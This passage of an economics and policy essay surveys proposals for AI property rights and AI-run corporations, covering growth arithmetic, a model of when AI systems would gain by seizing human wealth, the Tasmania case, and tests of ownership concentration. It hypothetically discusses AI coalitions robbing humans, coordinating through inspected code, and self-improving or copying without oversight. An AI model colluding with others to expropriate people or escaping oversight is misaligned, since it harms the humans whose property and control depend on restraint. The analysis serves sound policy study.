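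Salib and Goldstein accept that these incentives fail once an AI can win with almost no losses and gains nothing from human work. To delay that point, they would forbid AI systems to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. They would also not let AI systems copy themselves freely, since copies that coordinate easily could upset the balance.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a short version of a longer paper, makes an economic argument for AI rights by comparing AI systems that own nothing to serfs. It cites an estimate that the end of Russian serfdom raised national output by nearly 18%. An AI system that could keep its earnings would have more reason to work hard, invent things and move to the most useful job. The comparison is weaker if developers can train AI systems to want to do good work, which landlords could not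 do with serfs.

In the Windfall Trust's example, AI systems consume half of all resources, but faster growth eventually makes the economy more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been, so humans also end up with more. If AI rights raised growth from 4% to 6% a year, humans would come out ahead after about 36 years. If they raised it from 20% to 30%, it would take about nine. But AI systems don't retire or raise children, so they might save nearly everything and own more than half of the economy before long. People could then be much richer than today while owning a shrinking share of the economy.

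Developers would also need a reason to build AI systems they didn't own. The Windfall Trust piece suggests giving developers a share of the systems' earnings. If AI systems earned half of all income and four developers received 30% of that, the four would get 15% of all income. In Goldstein and Salib's own scenario for 2045, competition leaves four AI companies with only a tiny fraction of that. Unless the law limited the developers' share to roughly what training cost, AI rights could make these companies richer than they would otherwise be.

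### The fear of being next

If AI systems became much stronger than people, human property would depend on their restraint. Guive's *The case for AI property rights* argues that this restraint could last. If a coalition of AI systems robbed humans, each member would worry that it might be robbed next. Others would stop working and investing for fear of being robbed too, leaving less to buy.

A simple model shows how much fear this requires. Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth and equally rich AI systems own the rest. If the AI systems seize the humans' share and divide it equally, the wealth of each is multiplied by 1/(1 − h). But suppose the seizure also creates a probability p that each system later loses everything. Its expected wealth is then

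(1 − p)/(1 − h)

times what it had before, so the seizure pays only if p is less than h. If humans own 10% of all wealth, a risk of more than one in ten protects them. If they own 1%, a risk of more than one in a hundred is enough. Being relatively poor would make people safer, because there would be less to steal.

The argument is plausible when nobody knows who will be strong in ten years, because someone who is powerful now may want firm property rights in case a rival overtakes them. It is much weaker when the gap in power is large, known and unlikely to close, because the strong can then agree to respect one another's property but not that of the weak. Young people have a reason not to rob pensioners, since they would have to expect the same treatment in old age, but AI systems don't have this reason to respect human property because they will never become human.

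AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) discusses a hard historical case, the British settlement of Tasmania. Within about thirty years of the British arrival in 1803, war, disease and forced removal had reduced the Aboriginal population from several thousand to a few hundred. The settlers took the land but bought and sold it among themselves under British law. They could easily tell whose property the law would protect, so taking Aboriginal land gave them little reason to fear for their own.

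The same interview considers what might happen if AI systems suddenly became better at coordinating. If they could inspect one another's code and make unbreakable promises, they might rob humans and still trust one another. Property owned jointly by humans and AI systems would be safer, because nobody could seize the human share without also harming the AI owners. Fear of being robbed next also does little to restrain human oligarchs if everyone else is too weak to threaten them.

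### A thousand A-corps with many owners or three

Two hypothetical economies each have 1,000 equally large A-corps. In the varied economy, 1,000 people own one A-corp each, and 100 A-corps run on each of ten developers' models. In the uniform economy, three people own all the A-corps in equal shares, and every A-corp runs on the same model. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration gives very different results depending on whether a regulator counts A-corps, owners or model developers.

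| What the regulator counts | Varied economy | Uniform economy |
|---|---|---|
| A-corps | 10 | 10 |
| Owners | 10 | 3,333 |
| Models | 1,000 | 10,000 |

A regulator that counted only A-corps would find no difference. The registry would reveal the owners if it recorded the people who ultimately benefit and if people other than investigators could see it. It would also need to record which model each A-corp used, which the basic proposal doesn't include.

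The varied economy starts with dispersed power, but it could fail the dispersal test through luck alone. Suppose each A-corp's growth varies randomly and independently from year to year, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The ten largest would hold 1% of all assets at the start, about 16% after 20 years and around 40% after 50, even if all managers were equally good. New A-corps, taxes and the division of fortunes among heirs could counteract this. Power could also become concentrated if successful owners bought out the others, though the registry would let a competition authority see the purchases in time to stop them.

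The uniform economy starts out concentrated, so it has to pass the shrinkage test. The three owners' share would fall only if newcomers grew faster than the owners did. A newcomer could rent the same model, but the three could sell at a loss in the newcomer's market for years and cover the losses with profits from elsewhere. The model's developer might also give its three largest customers better terms. Unless the owners spent heavily or fell out with each other, their share would probably not shrink. In the varied economy, an owner with a 20% share would find it harder to keep rivals out, because they could use other models. But random growth alone wouldn't reduce that owner's lead, so this economy might not pass the shrinkage test either.

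The reversal test depends on whether the government can still enforce its decisions. In the varied economy, no single owner could do much harm by threatening to close an A-corp, though the owners might lobby together against taxes. In the uniform economy, three people could threaten to close every A-corp at once. But if the courts still had power over them, breaking up their holdings would be unusually simple. Each A-corp already has its own assets, contracts and managers, so a judge could order the three to sell 990 A-corps without splitting up any business.

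New owners wouldn't make the A-corps independent of the single model. Arbel and colleagues suggest that voters could require developers to train models in different ways, to prevent a "monoculture of AI goals". Such a rule would help only if other developers had survived to supply different models.
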